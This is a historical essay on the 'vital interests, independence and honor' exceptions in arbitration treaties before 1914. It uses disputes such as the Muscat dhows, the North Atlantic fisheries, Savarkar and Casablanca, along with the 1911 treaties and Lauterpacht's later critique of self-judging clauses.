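By Hull's figures, thirty-five delegations would accept a general duty with exceptions for vital interests, independence and honor, and thirty-one would accept the proposed list without them. The difference was only four votes, but the committee had already removed most of the subjects for which a government might have wanted the exceptions.

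The majority could not adopt the treaty, because the conference required near unanimity for a convention. Choate protested that a small minority was stopping a large majority from doing its duty. Mérey answered that a diplomatic conference, unlike a parliament, had no majority and minority. Choate's own instructions from Elihu Root, the secretary of state, were closer to Mérey's view. In *The Two Hague Conferences* (1913), Choate quoted Root's statement that the object was "agreement, and not compulsion".

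The commission instead adopted a declaration recognizing the principle of obligatory arbitration. It stated that certain disputes, especially those about the meaning of treaties, were suitable for obligatory arbitration "without any restriction whatever", but it did not oblige any state to arbitrate them. Choate called this a surrender of the position the majority had already won, and the United States abstained. Germany, which had voted against every class on the list, voted for the declaration.

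## Disputes that tested the treaties, 1904 to 1914

Kriege argued in 1907 that the exceptions made arbitration obligatory in name only. If he was right, governments whose treaties contained them would have arbitrated no more of their disputes than governments with no treaty, and would have invoked the exceptions whenever they wanted to refuse. Fry held that even a feeble promise carried moral weight. If he was right, some governments would have arbitrated disputes that the exceptions let them withhold, and a government that refused would have found it embarrassing.

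The number of arbitrations does not show whether the treaties led governments to arbitrate. In 1912 Myers put the number since 1900 at about 150 and wrote that most took place under treaties, but he did not say how many of those treaties contained the exceptions. He also had no count of the disputes that governments left unarbitrated. The governments that signed treaties with each other were also often those with the most to quarrel about. Myers calculated that the world's forty-nine sovereign states would need 1,176 treaties to link every pair, against the 154 on his list, and he thought most states had too little contact to need them. Even a treaty that required nothing would therefore have tended to coincide with frequent arbitration.

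Individual disputes tell more, because a special agreement usually records why the two governments were arbitrating.

| Dispute | General treaty between the parties | Basis named in the special agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscat dhows (Britain and France) | 1903, with the clause | Article 1 of the 1903 treaty | Award, August 1905 |
| Casablanca deserters (France and Germany) | None | An accord of November 10, 1908 | Award, May 1909 |
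| North Atlantic fisheries (Britain and the United States) | 1908, with the clause | The 1908 treaty | Award, September 1910 |
| Savarkar (Britain and France) | 1903, renewed in 1908 | Notes of October 4 and 5, 1910 | Award, February 1911 |
| Tripoli (Italy and Turkey) | None | No special agreement | War, September 1911 |
| The Austro-Hungarian demands (Austria-Hungary and Serbia) | None | No special agreement | War, July 1914 |

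All three disputes between treaty partners went to arbitration, but only one of the other disputes did. This seems to support Fry's view, but the treaty partners were on good terms and the other pairs were rivals, which may also explain the difference.

### The Muscat dhows

On October 13, 1904, Lansdowne and Cambon signed a special agreement under their 1903 treaty to arbitrate a dispute over Muscat, a state in southeastern Arabia whose independence Britain and France had promised each other in 1862 to respect. France had given some of the sultan's subjects papers that allowed them to fly the French flag on their dhows, the sailing vessels of the region. The owners, their crews and their families then claimed privileges that limited the sultan's jurisdiction over them. In the UK Treaty Series' *Agreements between the United Kingdom and France Referring to Arbitration* (1905), the two governments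 submit these questions to arbitration "in accordance with the provisions of Article I" of the 1903 treaty.

Article 1 excluded disputes that concerned the interests of third parties. Britain and France still arbitrated their dispute over how far the sultan of Muscat ruled his own subjects, although it directly concerned him. This suggests that governments read the exceptions narrowly when they wanted to arbitrate. A self-judging clause allows this, but it also allows governments to read the exceptions broadly to avoid arbitration.

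Either government could also have claimed an exception. The New Zealand Herald reported in 1905 that the British government of India practically had suzerainty over Muscat, so a British minister could plausibly have called the matter a vital interest. A French minister could have cited the honor of the flag. But the Herald also described French interests there as slight, and guessed that Britain wanted to end an old irritation now that the two nations were friendly.

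The terms made obstruction difficult. Each government named one arbitrator, and the king of Italy would choose the umpire if the two arbitrators could not agree on one within a month. The tribunal was formed a few days late, so the governments moved the deadline for their written cases from January 13 to February 1, 1905.

The arbitrators held that flying the French flag did not exempt the owners, crews or their families from the sultan's jurisdiction, according to the end of the award in the Qatar Digital Library's *Muscat Arbitration*. France therefore lost part of what it had put at risk by arbitrating. The case shows that the treaty could work and that the special agreement need not become a second chance to refuse arbitration. It is weak evidence of a duty to arbitrate, since neither government seems to have wanted to refuse.

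### The North Atlantic fisheries

Britain and the United States had more at stake in their dispute over fishing. In 1818 Britain had granted Americans the liberty to fish "forever", in common with British subjects, off parts of Newfoundland and Labrador and around the Magdalen Islands. In return, the Americans had given up fishing within three miles of Britain's other North American coasts. Root and Bryce put seven questions about these terms to arbitrators in the special agreement of January 27, 1909, which the US State Department prints.

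The first question was whether Britain, Canada or Newfoundland could regulate the American fishermen without American consent. Britain claimed the power to make reasonable rules about seasons, hours and equipment. The United States answered that such rules did not bind its fishermen unless the two governments had agreed that they were necessary and fair and the United States joined in enforcing them. Other questions were where the three-mile limit began in a bay, whether American vessels could hire foreigners as crew, and whether they had to report at customs houses or pay harbor dues.

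If the American argument had prevailed, a foreign government could have vetoed laws for British waters. Britain could have said, with some justification, that this affected its independence. It went to arbitration instead, and accepted the further risk that either side could ask the tribunal, under Article 2 of the special agreement, whether a particular law or official act of the other was consistent with the 1818 convention. Each side promised to comply with the answer.

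Both governments plainly believed they were acting under their general treaty. The title of the special agreement places it under the treaty of April 4, 1908, and the preamble to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award of the Tribunal of Arbitration* (1910) describes the agreement as concluded "in conformity with" that treaty. The 1908 treaty gave the United States Senate and the Dominions each a formal opportunity to block or delay the case, but the case still reached The Hague.

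It is harder to say that the treaty caused the arbitration. Balch (1910), writing while the case was pending, called the fisheries "a fruitful bone of contention" and was glad that the two powers had not let them become a cause of war. The quarrel was already old when Root and Bryce signed the general treaty. They also considered existing disputes at that time, since they exchanged notes excluding money claims and boundary waters, but they did not exclude the fisheries. The two governments in effect agreed to arbitrate after the dispute had arisen, much as they had with the *Alabama* claims, and they knew what they could lose.

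The most demanding promise in the special agreement concerned later disputes. Under Article 4, the tribunal would recommend rules and a procedure for future disagreements about the fishing. If the governments adopted neither those nor others of their own, any later difference over the 1818 convention or the award would go to the Permanent Court of Arbitration by a summary procedure. Britain and the United States accepted this duty without the exception for vital interests, independence and honor that they had thought necessary in their general treaty nine months earlier, but it covered only one subject, which they now understood well.

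### Savarkar's escape at Marseilles

Unlike the fisheries quarrel, the Savarkar dispute began after the parties, Britain and France, had signed their treaty, so they could not have allowed for it. In July 1910 the British were sending Vinayak Damodar Savarkar, an Indian accused of abetting murder, from London to India for trial when his ship, the *Morea*, stopped at Marseilles. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Arrest and Return of Savarkar* (1911), he climbed out of a porthole on the morning of July 8, swam to the quay and ran. A French gendarme caught him after about five hundred meters and took him back on board, helped by a member of the crew and two Indian policemen. The gendarme thought Savarkar was a sailor who might have committed an offense on the ship. The *Morea* sailed the next day, and France demanded the prisoner back.

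Both governments had grounds to invoke the clause. Barclay counted the right to shelter political refugees among a state's vital interests, and France might have argued that a fugitive who had reached French soil should have received that protection. But France was the claimant and wanted a ruling. Britain had a stronger motive to refuse arbitration, because it already held the prisoner and would keep him if the case went no further. It could have argued that prosecuting revolutionaries in India was vital to British rule there.

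Britain agreed to arbitrate all the same. *The Case of Savarkar* (1911), in the New Zealand newspaper Dominion, reports that the parties also agreed to withhold any sentence until the award. Britain could have done nothing, so its willingness to let a dispute with France delay a criminal punishment in India was a real concession.

This case comes close to the best kind of evidence that the treaty mattered, because a government had both a reason to refuse arbitration and a clause it could have used to do so. But the governments' special agreement, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement between the United Kingdom and France Referring to Arbitration* (1910), does not mention the treaty and refers only to an exchange of notes on October 4 and 5. Perhaps Grey and Cambon took the treaty for granted, or one of them did not want to concede that such a dispute fell under it. Britain may also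 have agreed because it valued French friendship, and it might have done the same if the 1903 treaty had lapsed.

Britain also risked less than it might seem. The tribunal was asked only whether "the rules of international law" required Britain to return Savarkar, so France could not win on sympathy for a refugee. The tribunal found that everyone involved had acted in good faith and that nobody had violated French sovereignty. It accepted that the arrest and handover were irregular, but it knew of no rule that obliged a state to give up a prisoner because of a foreign official's mistake, so Britain kept him.

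### Honor at Casablanca

France and Germany arbitrated a more dangerous quarrel, although they had not promised to. On September 25, 1908, six deserters from the French Foreign Legion, three of them German, tried to board a German steamer at Casablanca, a Moroccan port occupied by French troops. Staff of the German consulate were escorting them. French servicemen seized the deserters, threatened the escort with a revolver and beat a Moroccan soldier who worked for the consulate.

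France and Germany were both ready to arbitrate, but the German chancellor, Bülow, first demanded an apology. The Spectator (1909) wrote that this demand very nearly caused a European war, and that Bülow fortunately withdrew it after the publication of a French report on the incident. An apology would have decided the question of honor before the arbitrators met, so by dropping the demand Bülow left that question to them as well.

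The two governments' requests to the tribunal show that the dispute was still largely about honor. Germany asked for a declaration that French agents had "attacked, maltreated, outraged and threatened" its own agents. France asked the tribunal to find that its men had only defended themselves. Germany also asked for the release of the three German deserters, but their detention alone would not normally have brought a great power close to war.

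No general treaty obliged either country to arbitrate. Myers lists only two such treaties for Germany, with Britain and Venezuela. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Compromis of Arbitration* (1908), the governments relied on their accord of November 10 and took procedural rules from the 1907 Hague convention, which they had signed but not yet ratified.

Three of the five arbitrators had argued about obligatory arbitration at The Hague the year before. France appointed Fry and Renault, Germany appointed Kriege and the Italian jurist Fusinato, and Hammarskjöld, a former Swedish minister of justice, presided. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Arbitrator as Diplomat*, Kriege and Renault had also drafted the terms of the arbitration for their governments. Two of the five judges were therefore hardly independent of the parties.

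They finished within five days of the last hearing. The award, in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Deserters of Casablanca* (1909), spreads the blame:

- The secretary of the German consulate committed "a grave and manifest error" by trying to get deserters who were not German onto the ship.
- The consulate had no right to protect the German deserters either, but its officers were not at fault, because the law was so unsettled.
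- The French military authorities should have respected the protection that the consulate was in fact giving.
- French soldiers had no justification for the revolver threat or for beating the consulate's soldier after he had stopped resisting.

Germany's consul had jurisdiction over Germans in Morocco, and France's army had jurisdiction over its own soldiers, so the German legionnaires came under both. The tribunal reasoned that the army's claim prevailed in territory that it actually controlled, so France did not have to hand the men over. The criticism of French conduct gave Germany something to show for its complaint. *The Arbitrator as Diplomat* describes the opinion as perfunctory, palatable to both sides and devoid of legal reasoning, but the last charge is too harsh given the tribunal's reasoning on jurisdiction.

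The Casablanca case supports Bryce's view that questions of honor are the ones that most need a third party, and it weakens the argument that honor had to be excepted because judges cannot handle it. It also casts doubt on the need for general arbitration treaties, since France and Germany settled the dispute without one. Britain and Russia had no such treaty either when they used a commission of inquiry in a similar emergency, after Russian warships fired on British fishing boats at the Dogger Bank in 1904.

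France and Germany later accepted a duty to arbitrate on a limited subject. In letters accompanying their conventions of November 4, 1911, on Morocco and the Congo, quoted by Myers, the two governments promised to arbitrate any difference over the meaning or application of the conventions that diplomacy could not settle. The quoted passage contains no exception for honor or vital interests. Like Britain and the United States with the fisheries, France and Germany omitted the clause once they could roughly foresee what they might dispute. Marschall had made much the same argument in 1907 when he defended Germany's preference for separate treaties.

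### Italy's ultimatum of 1911

In September 1911 Italy demanded that Turkey let it occupy Tripoli and Cyrenaica, Turkish provinces in what is now Libya. The full text of the demand, in Papers Past's *The Ultimatum*, begins with the disorder and neglect in which Turkey had allegedly left them. The Italian foreign minister, San Giuliano, wrote that changing this was "a vital interest of the very first order" for Italy because the provinces lay so close to its coasts. He also complained that the Turkish authorities obstructed Italian businesses and stirred up hostility that endangered Italian residents. He wrote that Italy had to protect its "dignity and its interests", and gave Turkey twenty-four hours to answer.

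San Giuliano justified the invasion in words close to those of the vital interests clause, but Italy was not invoking such a clause, because it had no general arbitration treaty with Turkey. Italy had eighteen arbitration treaties on Myers's list, and Turkey had none with any country. The list leaves out arbitration clauses in commercial treaties, so Italy may have owed Turkey a narrower duty to arbitrate trade disputes.

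As The Spectator (1911) noted, Italy admitted in its ultimatum that Turkey had recently offered redress. Turkey was willing to grant economic concessions compatible with its treaties and dignity, but San Giuliano declined to discuss them, saying that past experience showed negotiation was useless. According to 1914-1918-online, Turkey tried again to negotiate in its reply of September 29, and Italy declared war later that day.

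A treaty on the 1903 model would have changed little. Arbitrators could have ruled on the complaints about Italian businesses, at least where those businesses had treaty rights, but they could not have awarded Italy two provinces to which it claimed no legal title. Italy could in any case have refused a Turkish request for arbitration in the same words it actually used. Under an unrestricted treaty, like the one it had with Denmark, Italy would have been openly breaking a promise, but it is hard to believe that this would have stopped a government willing to seize territory on a day's notice.

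### Serbia's offer in July 1914

After the heir to the Austrian throne was assassinated in June 1914, Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and sent it a forty-eight-hour ultimatum. The text, in Milestone Documents' *Austro-Hungarian Ultimatum to Serbia and the Serbian Reply* (1914), begins by quoting a 1909 declaration in which Serbia had promised to stop opposing the annexation of Bosnia. Serbia accepted much of the ultimatum. Milestone Documents identifies one demand that it refused outright, which was to let Austro-Hungarian officials conduct investigations on Serbian territory.

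Serbia then offered, if Austria-Hungary was not satisfied, to accept a peaceful settlement through either the court at The Hague or the great powers that had helped to draw up the 1909 declaration. Barclay quotes the offer in the preface to his book. Serbia evidently distinguished between investigators sent by its opponent and judges it would help to choose.

The Austro-Hungarian minister in Belgrade told the Serbian government that he would compare its reply with his instructions. A Serbian dispatch in the World War I Document Archive records that he soon sent a note saying he was not satisfied and was leaving that evening with his whole staff. Austria-Hungary declared war on July 28.

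Austria-Hungary had no arbitration treaty with Serbia to set aside. The five Austro-Hungarian treaties Myers lists are with Brazil, Britain, Portugal, Switzerland and the United States. His list stops in July 1912, but Austria-Hungary and Serbia are very unlikely to have signed a treaty in the next two years.

The *Austro-Hungarian Red Book* (online 2015), which gives the government's official justification, refers to protecting "legitimate interests" but mainly argues that Austria-Hungary had to insist on settling directly with Serbia alone. It says the government refused Russia's request for a longer time limit because Serbia would have used the time for "underhanded procrastination" and other powers might have intervened on Serbia's side. A case at The Hague would have had both drawbacks, since it would have taken months and given foreigners a part in the decision.

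In 1907 Mérey, Austria-Hungary's delegate, compared an offer of arbitration to a pistol at the other government's breast. In 1914 Serbia made such an offer to Austria-Hungary, and the two states were at war within days. The moral pressure Fry relied on had little time to build up, and Austria-Hungary had made no promise to arbitrate that other governments could press it to keep. Even if the two states had signed a treaty with the vital interests clause, Austria-Hungary could have said that the murder of the heir to its throne touched its honor, and few governments would have called the claim dishonest.

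Neither war shows that the clause let a state escape a duty to arbitrate, because Italy and Austria-Hungary had never agreed to arbitrate with these opponents. The lack of a treaty is also unlikely to have caused either war. Myers observed that neighbors and close rivals were naturally careful about promising to arbitrate. Bad relations probably explain both the missing treaties and the wars, just as good relations help to explain Britain's treaties and arbitrations with its two partners.

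### Whether any government invoked the clause

No government formally refused arbitration by citing the clause in any of these six disputes. Three of the pairs of states had no clause to cite, and the other pairs all took their disputes to arbitration. The disputes therefore hardly tested Kriege's prediction that governments would use the exceptions whenever it suited them.

Refusals may well have occurred in other disputes. Britain and the United States, for example, quarreled over Panama Canal tolls from 1912 to 1914, and their 1908 treaty was in force for at least the first part of that time. A government could also have refused in a conversation between a minister and an ambassador, without writing the word "honor" anywhere.

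The clause could have worked without anybody invoking it. A foreign ministry that expected its partner to plead a vital interest might decide not to ask for arbitration, leaving no request in the diplomatic record. That expectation may have played some part in the Newfoundland bargain of 1904. One would therefore expect no recorded refusals whether governments took the promise to arbitrate seriously or thought it too weak to be worth citing.

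The Scottish jurist James Lorimer had raised a related doubt about arbitration in general in the 1880s. Barclay quotes him asking whether arbitrators were left with the disputes that diplomats had always settled, perhaps just as surely and more quietly. Barclay replied that if diplomats could have settled these disputes so easily, they probably would have. His answer is fair for the Atlantic fisheries, which diplomats had failed to settle for generations. It is less convincing for Muscat, because Lansdowne and Cambon could probably have included the dhow dispute in the large bargain they had struck six months earlier.

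The clearest pleas of vital interest came from governments that had no treaty exception for it. Italy made one in 1911 to justify an invasion, and Nicaragua made another in 1917 to reject two judgments of the Central American court. Governments could claim that their vital interests came first without such an exception, but having one could make a refusal on those grounds lawful.

### Wehberg's claim about vital interests

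Wehberg argued in *Restrictive Clauses in International Arbitration Treaties* that arbitration had never settled a dispute over truly vital interests, not even in the *Alabama* and Newfoundland cases.

The claim is too strong when judged by what governments thought was at stake before they agreed to arbitrate. That test is fairer than taking a government's willingness to arbitrate as proof that its interest was not vital, which risks circularity because no case could then contradict the claim. Salisbury had thought the interests at stake in Venezuela's claim to British Guiana too important for unrestricted arbitration. Yet that dispute went to a tribunal of two British judges, two American judges appointed on Venezuela's behalf, and the Russian jurist Martens, so a single foreigner could cast the deciding vote, as Salisbury had feared. The example is imperfect because the fifty-year rule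 gave his government some protection.

Wehberg's claim is stronger if "vital" has the narrow meaning that Root preferred, an interest on which the life of the nation depends. Losing the fisheries case would have restricted Newfoundland's power to make laws, but it would not have threatened the existence of Britain or even of the colony. France and Germany came close to war over Casablanca, but they had little at stake there except prestige. Wehberg could have accepted that case without giving up his claim, because he distinguished honor from vital interests and criticized Zorn for not separating them sharply enough. The Casablanca case is much better evidence against the exception for honor than against the one for vital interests.

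Even if no government had ever arbitrated a vital interest in the narrow sense, that would not prove such disputes unsuitable for judges, because the stronger party may have expected to do better by force. In 1914, a year after Wehberg wrote, the party whose independence was in danger, Serbia, offered to go to The Hague.

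## The 1911 treaties that let someone else decide

Under the 1903 formula, a government that wanted to avoid arbitration could decide for itself that the exceptions covered its case. In August 1911, two treaties gave at least part of that decision to someone else. Britain and the United States signed one on August 3, and France and Denmark signed the other on August 9. Meanwhile, members of the Institute of International Law were considering what should happen once a government had claimed that its honor was at stake. Of these three attempts, only the Franco-Danish treaty took effect.

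### The Franco-Danish treaty

Article 1, in the translation Barclay prints, repeats the 1903 formula with all its exceptions. Article 2 then lists disputes in which neither government may invoke them:

- claims for damages, where both sides accept that compensation is due;
- contract debts that one government claims from the other on behalf of its citizens;
- the meaning and application of agreements on commerce and navigation;
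- the meaning and application of agreements on patents and other industrial property, copyright, private international law, the protection of workers, posts and telegraphs, weights and measures, public health, submarine cables, fisheries, the measurement of ships, and the trafficking of women.

Barclay traces this device to a treaty that nine American states signed in Mexico in January 1902. They declared that disputes about boundaries, navigation rights, diplomatic privileges and the meaning of treaties, among other subjects, did not involve independence or honor. The Interparliamentary Union developed the idea in a 1907 draft, which was the basis for the list that the Hague conference failed to adopt.

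France and Denmark accepted arbitration on much more than the delegates of 1907, who had failed to agree on patents, posts and telegraphs, public health, or commerce and navigation. Two governments on good terms could accept all of these because each had only one partner to consider. Denmark kept the ordinary vital interests clause with Britain, however, when it renewed their 1905 treaty for another five years in March 1911, as the UK Treaty Series' *Convention between the United Kingdom and Denmark* (1911) records.

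If the parties disagree, Article 3 of the Franco-Danish treaty lets the arbitrators decide whether a dispute is among those "to be submitted to obligatory arbitration" under Articles 1 and 2. Barclay took this to mean that the arbitrators would decide which of the two articles covered a case. On that reading, France could still decide for itself whether an Article 1 dispute affected its honor.

The wording of the treaty between France and Denmark supports the wider reading, that arbitrators could decide whether an exception applied. Article 1 requires arbitration only of disputes that do not affect a vital interest, independence or honor, so arbitrators could hardly say whether a dispute had to be arbitrated without deciding whether it affected one of these. The parties also did not add, as Belgium and Switzerland had in 1904, that each would judge the exceptions for itself. If this reading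 is right, France and Denmark kept the old exceptions but let arbitrators review their use. Barclay's list of cases taken to the Permanent Court of Arbitration includes none between the two countries, so no tribunal there had settled the point when he wrote.

Under Article 4, if the two governments had not concluded a special agreement within a year after one of them proposed a draft, either could ask the Permanent Court to draw it up. The other government could not block the request by denying that the treaty applied, which the 1907 Hague convention normally allowed, because Article 3 left that question to the arbitrators.

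A government could still refuse to help appoint the commission that would write the special agreement. The treaty named nobody to make the appointments in its place, whereas the treaty between Italy and the Netherlands let the king of Sweden do so. But a government that refused would have been openly obstructing the procedure, with no exception to cite.

### A dispute over port dues

Suppose France imposes a new charge on Danish ships in its ports, Denmark says the charge breaks a treaty of commerce and navigation, and negotiations fail. Under the 1903 formula, France could call the charge vital to its naval defense and refuse to arbitrate.

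Denmark replies that the dispute is about a commercial agreement, so France may not plead a vital interest under the 1911 treaty. Denmark sends France a draft special agreement. France can object to the draft for a year, but after that Denmark can apply to the Permanent Court on its own.

Once there is a tribunal, France may argue that the dispute is about defending a naval harbor, not the meaning of a commercial treaty. The arbitrators have to settle this first. If they find that the dispute is about the treaty, France's plea fails, however sincere, and they decide whether the charge is lawful. If they agree with France, the case can go ahead only under Article 1, where France may plead a vital interest. Whether the arbitrators could then reject that plea depends on how one reads Article 3.

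The delegates of 1907 had been unable to resolve the question of commercial treaties because they could not say in advance which disputes would remain purely legal. France and Denmark avoided that problem by leaving each dispute to be classified when it arose. In doing so, each accepted that it might have to arbitrate a commercial dispute that had become politically serious.

A dispute over trademarks would take longer, because for subjects in the last group on the list a government may insist on waiting for a final decision from its own courts, if they have jurisdiction. An award does not disturb earlier judgments, but the government must take, or propose to its legislature, the steps needed to make its courts follow the arbitrators' interpretation. A Danish manufacturer who had already lost in a French court would gain nothing from Denmark's victory, although a manufacturer with a later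 case might. These rules were a sensible answer to Marschall's warning in 1907 that arbitrators would overrule national courts.

The two governments exchanged ratifications on December 21, 1911, according to the *Arbitration Convention between Denmark and France* (1912). The treaty ran for five years and renewed automatically for further five-year periods unless a party gave notice. Barclay called it "perhaps the best drawn in existence", because governments could widen their duty to arbitrate by adding to the list as they gained experience. The praise for the drafting is fair, but France and Denmark were unlikely to fight, so their treaty is no evidence that two rivals would have accepted the same terms.

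### The Anglo-American test

Philander Knox, the American secretary of state, and Bryce signed the treaty between the United States and Britain. They intended it to replace the 1908 arbitration treaty and stated in the preamble that they wanted to remove some of the earlier treaty's exceptions. The United States also signed an identical treaty with France.

Article 1, which Barclay also prints, omits the old exceptions. A future dispute that diplomacy had failed to settle would go to arbitration if one party made a claim of right against the other, under a treaty or otherwise, and the dispute was "justiciable". The negotiators defined that word as capable of decision by the principles of law or equity.

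The Atlantic fisheries dispute would have qualified for arbitration under the 1911 treaties. The United States claimed rights under the convention of 1818, and judges could interpret that text, even though Britain might have said that the American argument threatened its independence. A demand that the other country change a policy would not have qualified if no treaty or rule of law restricted that policy, because the demand involved no claim of right.

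The treaty also created a Joint High Commission of Inquiry, and a dispute could pass through several stages:

1. Either government could ask for the commission to examine any dispute, even one that might not meet the tests in Article 1.
2. Either government could postpone this for up to a year from the request, to give diplomacy more time.
3. Each government appointed three of its own nationals to the commission, unless the two agreed on a different membership.
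4. The commissioners heard both sides, with power to take evidence on oath. They reported on the facts and the issues and could recommend a solution, but their report bound nobody.
5. If the governments disagreed about whether Article 1 covered the dispute, the commissioners decided. If at least five of the six said that it did, the dispute had to go to arbitration.
6. The governments then made a special agreement, in which the United States Senate and the Dominions had the same say as under the 1908 treaty.

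The fifth stage was the main innovation, because a foreign minister could no longer end the matter by declaring that the dispute fell outside the treaty. But a decision to send the dispute to arbitration needed five votes out of six, so at least two of the reluctant country's three commissioners had to agree. The Olney-Pauncefote treaty of 1897 had given each side the same protection against losing a territorial claim, and the 1911 treaties applied it to the preliminary question of whether to arbitrate at all. Each commissioner had to promise in writing to be impartial, but a government choosing its three members could probably guess how they would vote.

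The yearbook of the Institut de Droit International (1912) prints the parallel treaty between the United States and France with a phrase that means "or at least one" where the English text has "all but one". Read literally, this would have let a single commissioner send a case to arbitration. The wording is almost certainly a slip, but it shows how much depended on the size of the majority.

A government could also have blocked a case at the last stage. Britain and the United States excluded the articles of the 1907 Hague convention that let one party ask the Permanent Court to write the special agreement. Without the Senate's consent to that agreement, there would have been no arbitration, even after a unanimous finding by the commissioners. A refusal would have been hard to defend, however, because the treaty required arbitration after that finding.

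### Taft's argument and Root's answers

President Taft discussed the need for an outside decision in his book *The United States and Peace*. As Wilson explains it, reservation clauses often rest on the idea that no foreigner, however impartial, can safely decide when a nation's honor or vital interests are affected. In practice, this leaves only a duty to consider the question in good faith, and arbitration never becomes obligatory.

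This is a strong argument against leaving the decision to the interested government. It supports the Franco-Danish arrangement better than Taft's treaty, since the American commission would have had no foreign majority and the objecting country's nationals could have blocked a finding. Taft's negotiators moved the decision from the government to a commission, half of whose members that government would choose. That was still a real change, because commissioners sworn to be impartial would have had to vote on a definite question after hearing the other side.

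During the Senate's debate on these treaties, Root, by then a senator, was asked how the new test would treat the old exceptions. He accepted that most questions of honor could be justiciable, but not those on which a nation's life or independence depended. Wilson also quotes him as saying that the interests of third states could be justiciable only if those states took part in the proceedings.

If the commissioners had followed Root, the new test would have mattered most for claims of honor. A government accused of mistreating another's officials, as France was at Casablanca, could not have avoided arbitration by saying its honor was involved. Root's answer on third states was stricter than some earlier practice. Britain and France had arbitrated their dispute over Muscat without making the sultan a party, although it concerned his authority over his own subjects.

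### Barclay's objection

Barclay argued that the test of justiciability was, for practical purposes, the old vital interests clause "under another formula", because the negotiators had excluded every question of policy by limiting arbitration to claims of legal right.

He was right that the two formulas would often exclude the same disputes. A government that demands territory to which it has no legal title cannot bring a claim of right, and its opponent will usually regard the territory as vital. But the formulas differed when a dispute was important and judges could decide it by law, because only the old clause let a government withhold such a dispute on the ground of its importance.

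Barclay's objection also does not account for the commissioners' power to decide whether a dispute was arbitrable. His summary of the stages omits this power, although he prints the article that granted it. Under the treaty as signed, a government could not exclude a dispute merely by calling it a matter of policy.

The objection better fits the treaty as the Senate amended it. The senators struck out the commissioners' power and excluded subjects including immigration, the Monroe Doctrine and "purely governmental policy". The two countries never exchanged ratifications. In his report for the Institut de Droit International, Barclay remarked that the loss of the commissioners' power mattered much less once the Senate had added such broad exceptions. He still saw some value in the amended treaty, since the commission could inquire even into subjects the Senate had withheld from arbitration.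 In his later book, he praised the inquiry and the year's delay for taking a quarrel out of the hands of "an over-zealous public opinion" while diplomats looked for a solution.

### The Institute's plan for claims of honor

Wilson writes that the Institute of International Law worked out an elaborate plan in 1911 and 1912 for an international commission to act when a state claimed that its honor was involved. The Institute's yearbook gives a more modest account. Barclay, who reported for the committee on arbitration treaties, gave the Institute two texts in 1911. One was a clause to replace "national honor" and "vital interests" with more precise words. The other was a draft convention to limit those pleas without making states submit matters of grave national importance to foreign arbitrators.

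Barclay's 1912 draft, printed in the yearbook, provides no commission for claims of honor. Under it, states would arbitrate disputes over treaties that already contained an arbitration clause, and legal disputes, which Barclay defined narrowly as those that money could settle. They could add other subjects by notifying the Bureau at The Hague. The yearbook's preface mentions his report separately from the resolutions the Institute voted that year.

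If a government considered a dispute unsuitable for arbitration, the parties would, as far as possible, use a form of mediation from the Hague conventions. Each would choose another power to act for it. These two powers would negotiate for up to thirty days, while the parties stopped all direct communication about the dispute. If peaceful relations broke down, the mediators would look for an opportunity to restore them.

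Under this draft, a government would still decide alone whether to refuse arbitration, and nobody would examine whether it had good reason, but a refusal would lead to mediation. Barclay explained that the disputes most likely to cause war concerned power more than justice. To settle them, judges would have to consider the balance of power between states and the probable result of a war, and he could find no form of arbitration suited to that.

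Barclay's 1917 book contains a second draft that is closer to the purpose he described to the Institute in 1911, though he does not present it as the Institute's plan. If either government judged that a question involved its honor or a vital interest, a tribunal with no umpire would replace the ordinary one. Each side would appoint up to three judges, who could be its own nationals. With six judges, a decision would be final only if at least two of the three on one side joined those on the other.

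If too few judges agreed, they would write separate opinions and the parties would choose a friendly power to mediate. The mediator would appoint a jurist to report on the opinions, and the judges would then reconsider them with the jurist, who would have no vote. If they still disagreed, the Bureau would publish the opinions and the report.

A government that pleaded honor would therefore have had to argue its case, and if the judges remained divided, their reasons would have been published. Newspapers and parliaments would have had more information than a minister's bare refusal gave them, which might have increased the moral pressure Fry relied on. But Barclay's draft also excluded disputes affecting internal laws, independence or territorial integrity from arbitration, so a government might have been able to refuse arbitration without pleading honor.

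### Who decides, and with what effect

| Text | Who decides whether an exception or test applies | Test | Effect of the decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franco-Danish treaty | The arbitrators, at least on whether a subject is on the list | Listed subject, or legal dispute outside the old exceptions | The dispute goes to arbitration or falls outside the duty | In force from December 1911 |
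| Anglo-American treaty, as signed | Five of six commissioners, three from each country | A claim of right that law or equity can decide | The dispute must go to arbitration, subject to a special agreement | Never in force |
| 1912 draft for the Institut de Droit International | The government that objects to arbitration | Its own opinion that the dispute is unsuitable | Mediation, as far as possible | A draft only |

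Governments and lawyers were less willing to let others decide whether a dispute had to be arbitrated when the likely disputes were more serious. France and Denmark gave that decision to arbitrators, most clearly for a list of mainly commercial and technical subjects. Britain and the United States, which had more to quarrel about, each kept enough seats on the commission to block a finding. For disputes that might lead to war, Barclay left the decision with the government concerned and tried only to delay a break in relations.

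## Self-judging clauses before later courts

Before 1914 no court had to decide whether a state has a legal duty if it alone judges how far that duty extends. States set up the Permanent Court of International Justice after the First World War and replaced it with the International Court of Justice in 1946. Once governments could take an opponent to a permanent court, the question began to affect the outcome of cases.

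### Whether a self-judged duty binds

Hersch Lauterpacht, later a judge of the International Court, argued in a 1933 book that a duty is not a legal one if the party that owes it alone decides its extent. Kriege had made much the same complaint at The Hague in 1907. Lauterpacht also denied that a dispute's importance makes it unfit for legal decision, citing the *Alabama*, British Guiana and Atlantic fisheries arbitrations in support. If he was right, governments excluded disputes over vital interests from arbitration because they feared losing, and could not justify doing so by pointing to gaps in the law.

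Lauterpacht (1957) later defended the first argument by analogy with private law in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Hersch Lauterpacht*. He noted that the French Civil Code voids an obligation that depends on a condition the debtor controls. French courts likewise refused to enforce a contract to buy goods at a price that the parties would settle later. He saw no reason to treat governments more leniently.

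The 1903 formula is closer to a promise to pay unless payment would ruin the debtor, as judged by the debtor himself, than to a promise to pay "if I choose to," which creates no debt. A rich debtor who claims that payment would ruin him has broken his promise, even if nobody can see his accounts.

Wilson acknowledged this duty of good faith in 1929, though he meant it as a criticism of such clauses. His wording still implies that a government breaks its promise if it never considers the matter or lies about its conclusion.

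Lauterpacht once held a similar view. In a 1953 report to the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists, he wrote that the duty of good faith could keep a self-judged obligation legally binding. By 1957 he had changed his mind and thought that this duty has legal meaning only if someone impartial can determine whether the state has kept it.

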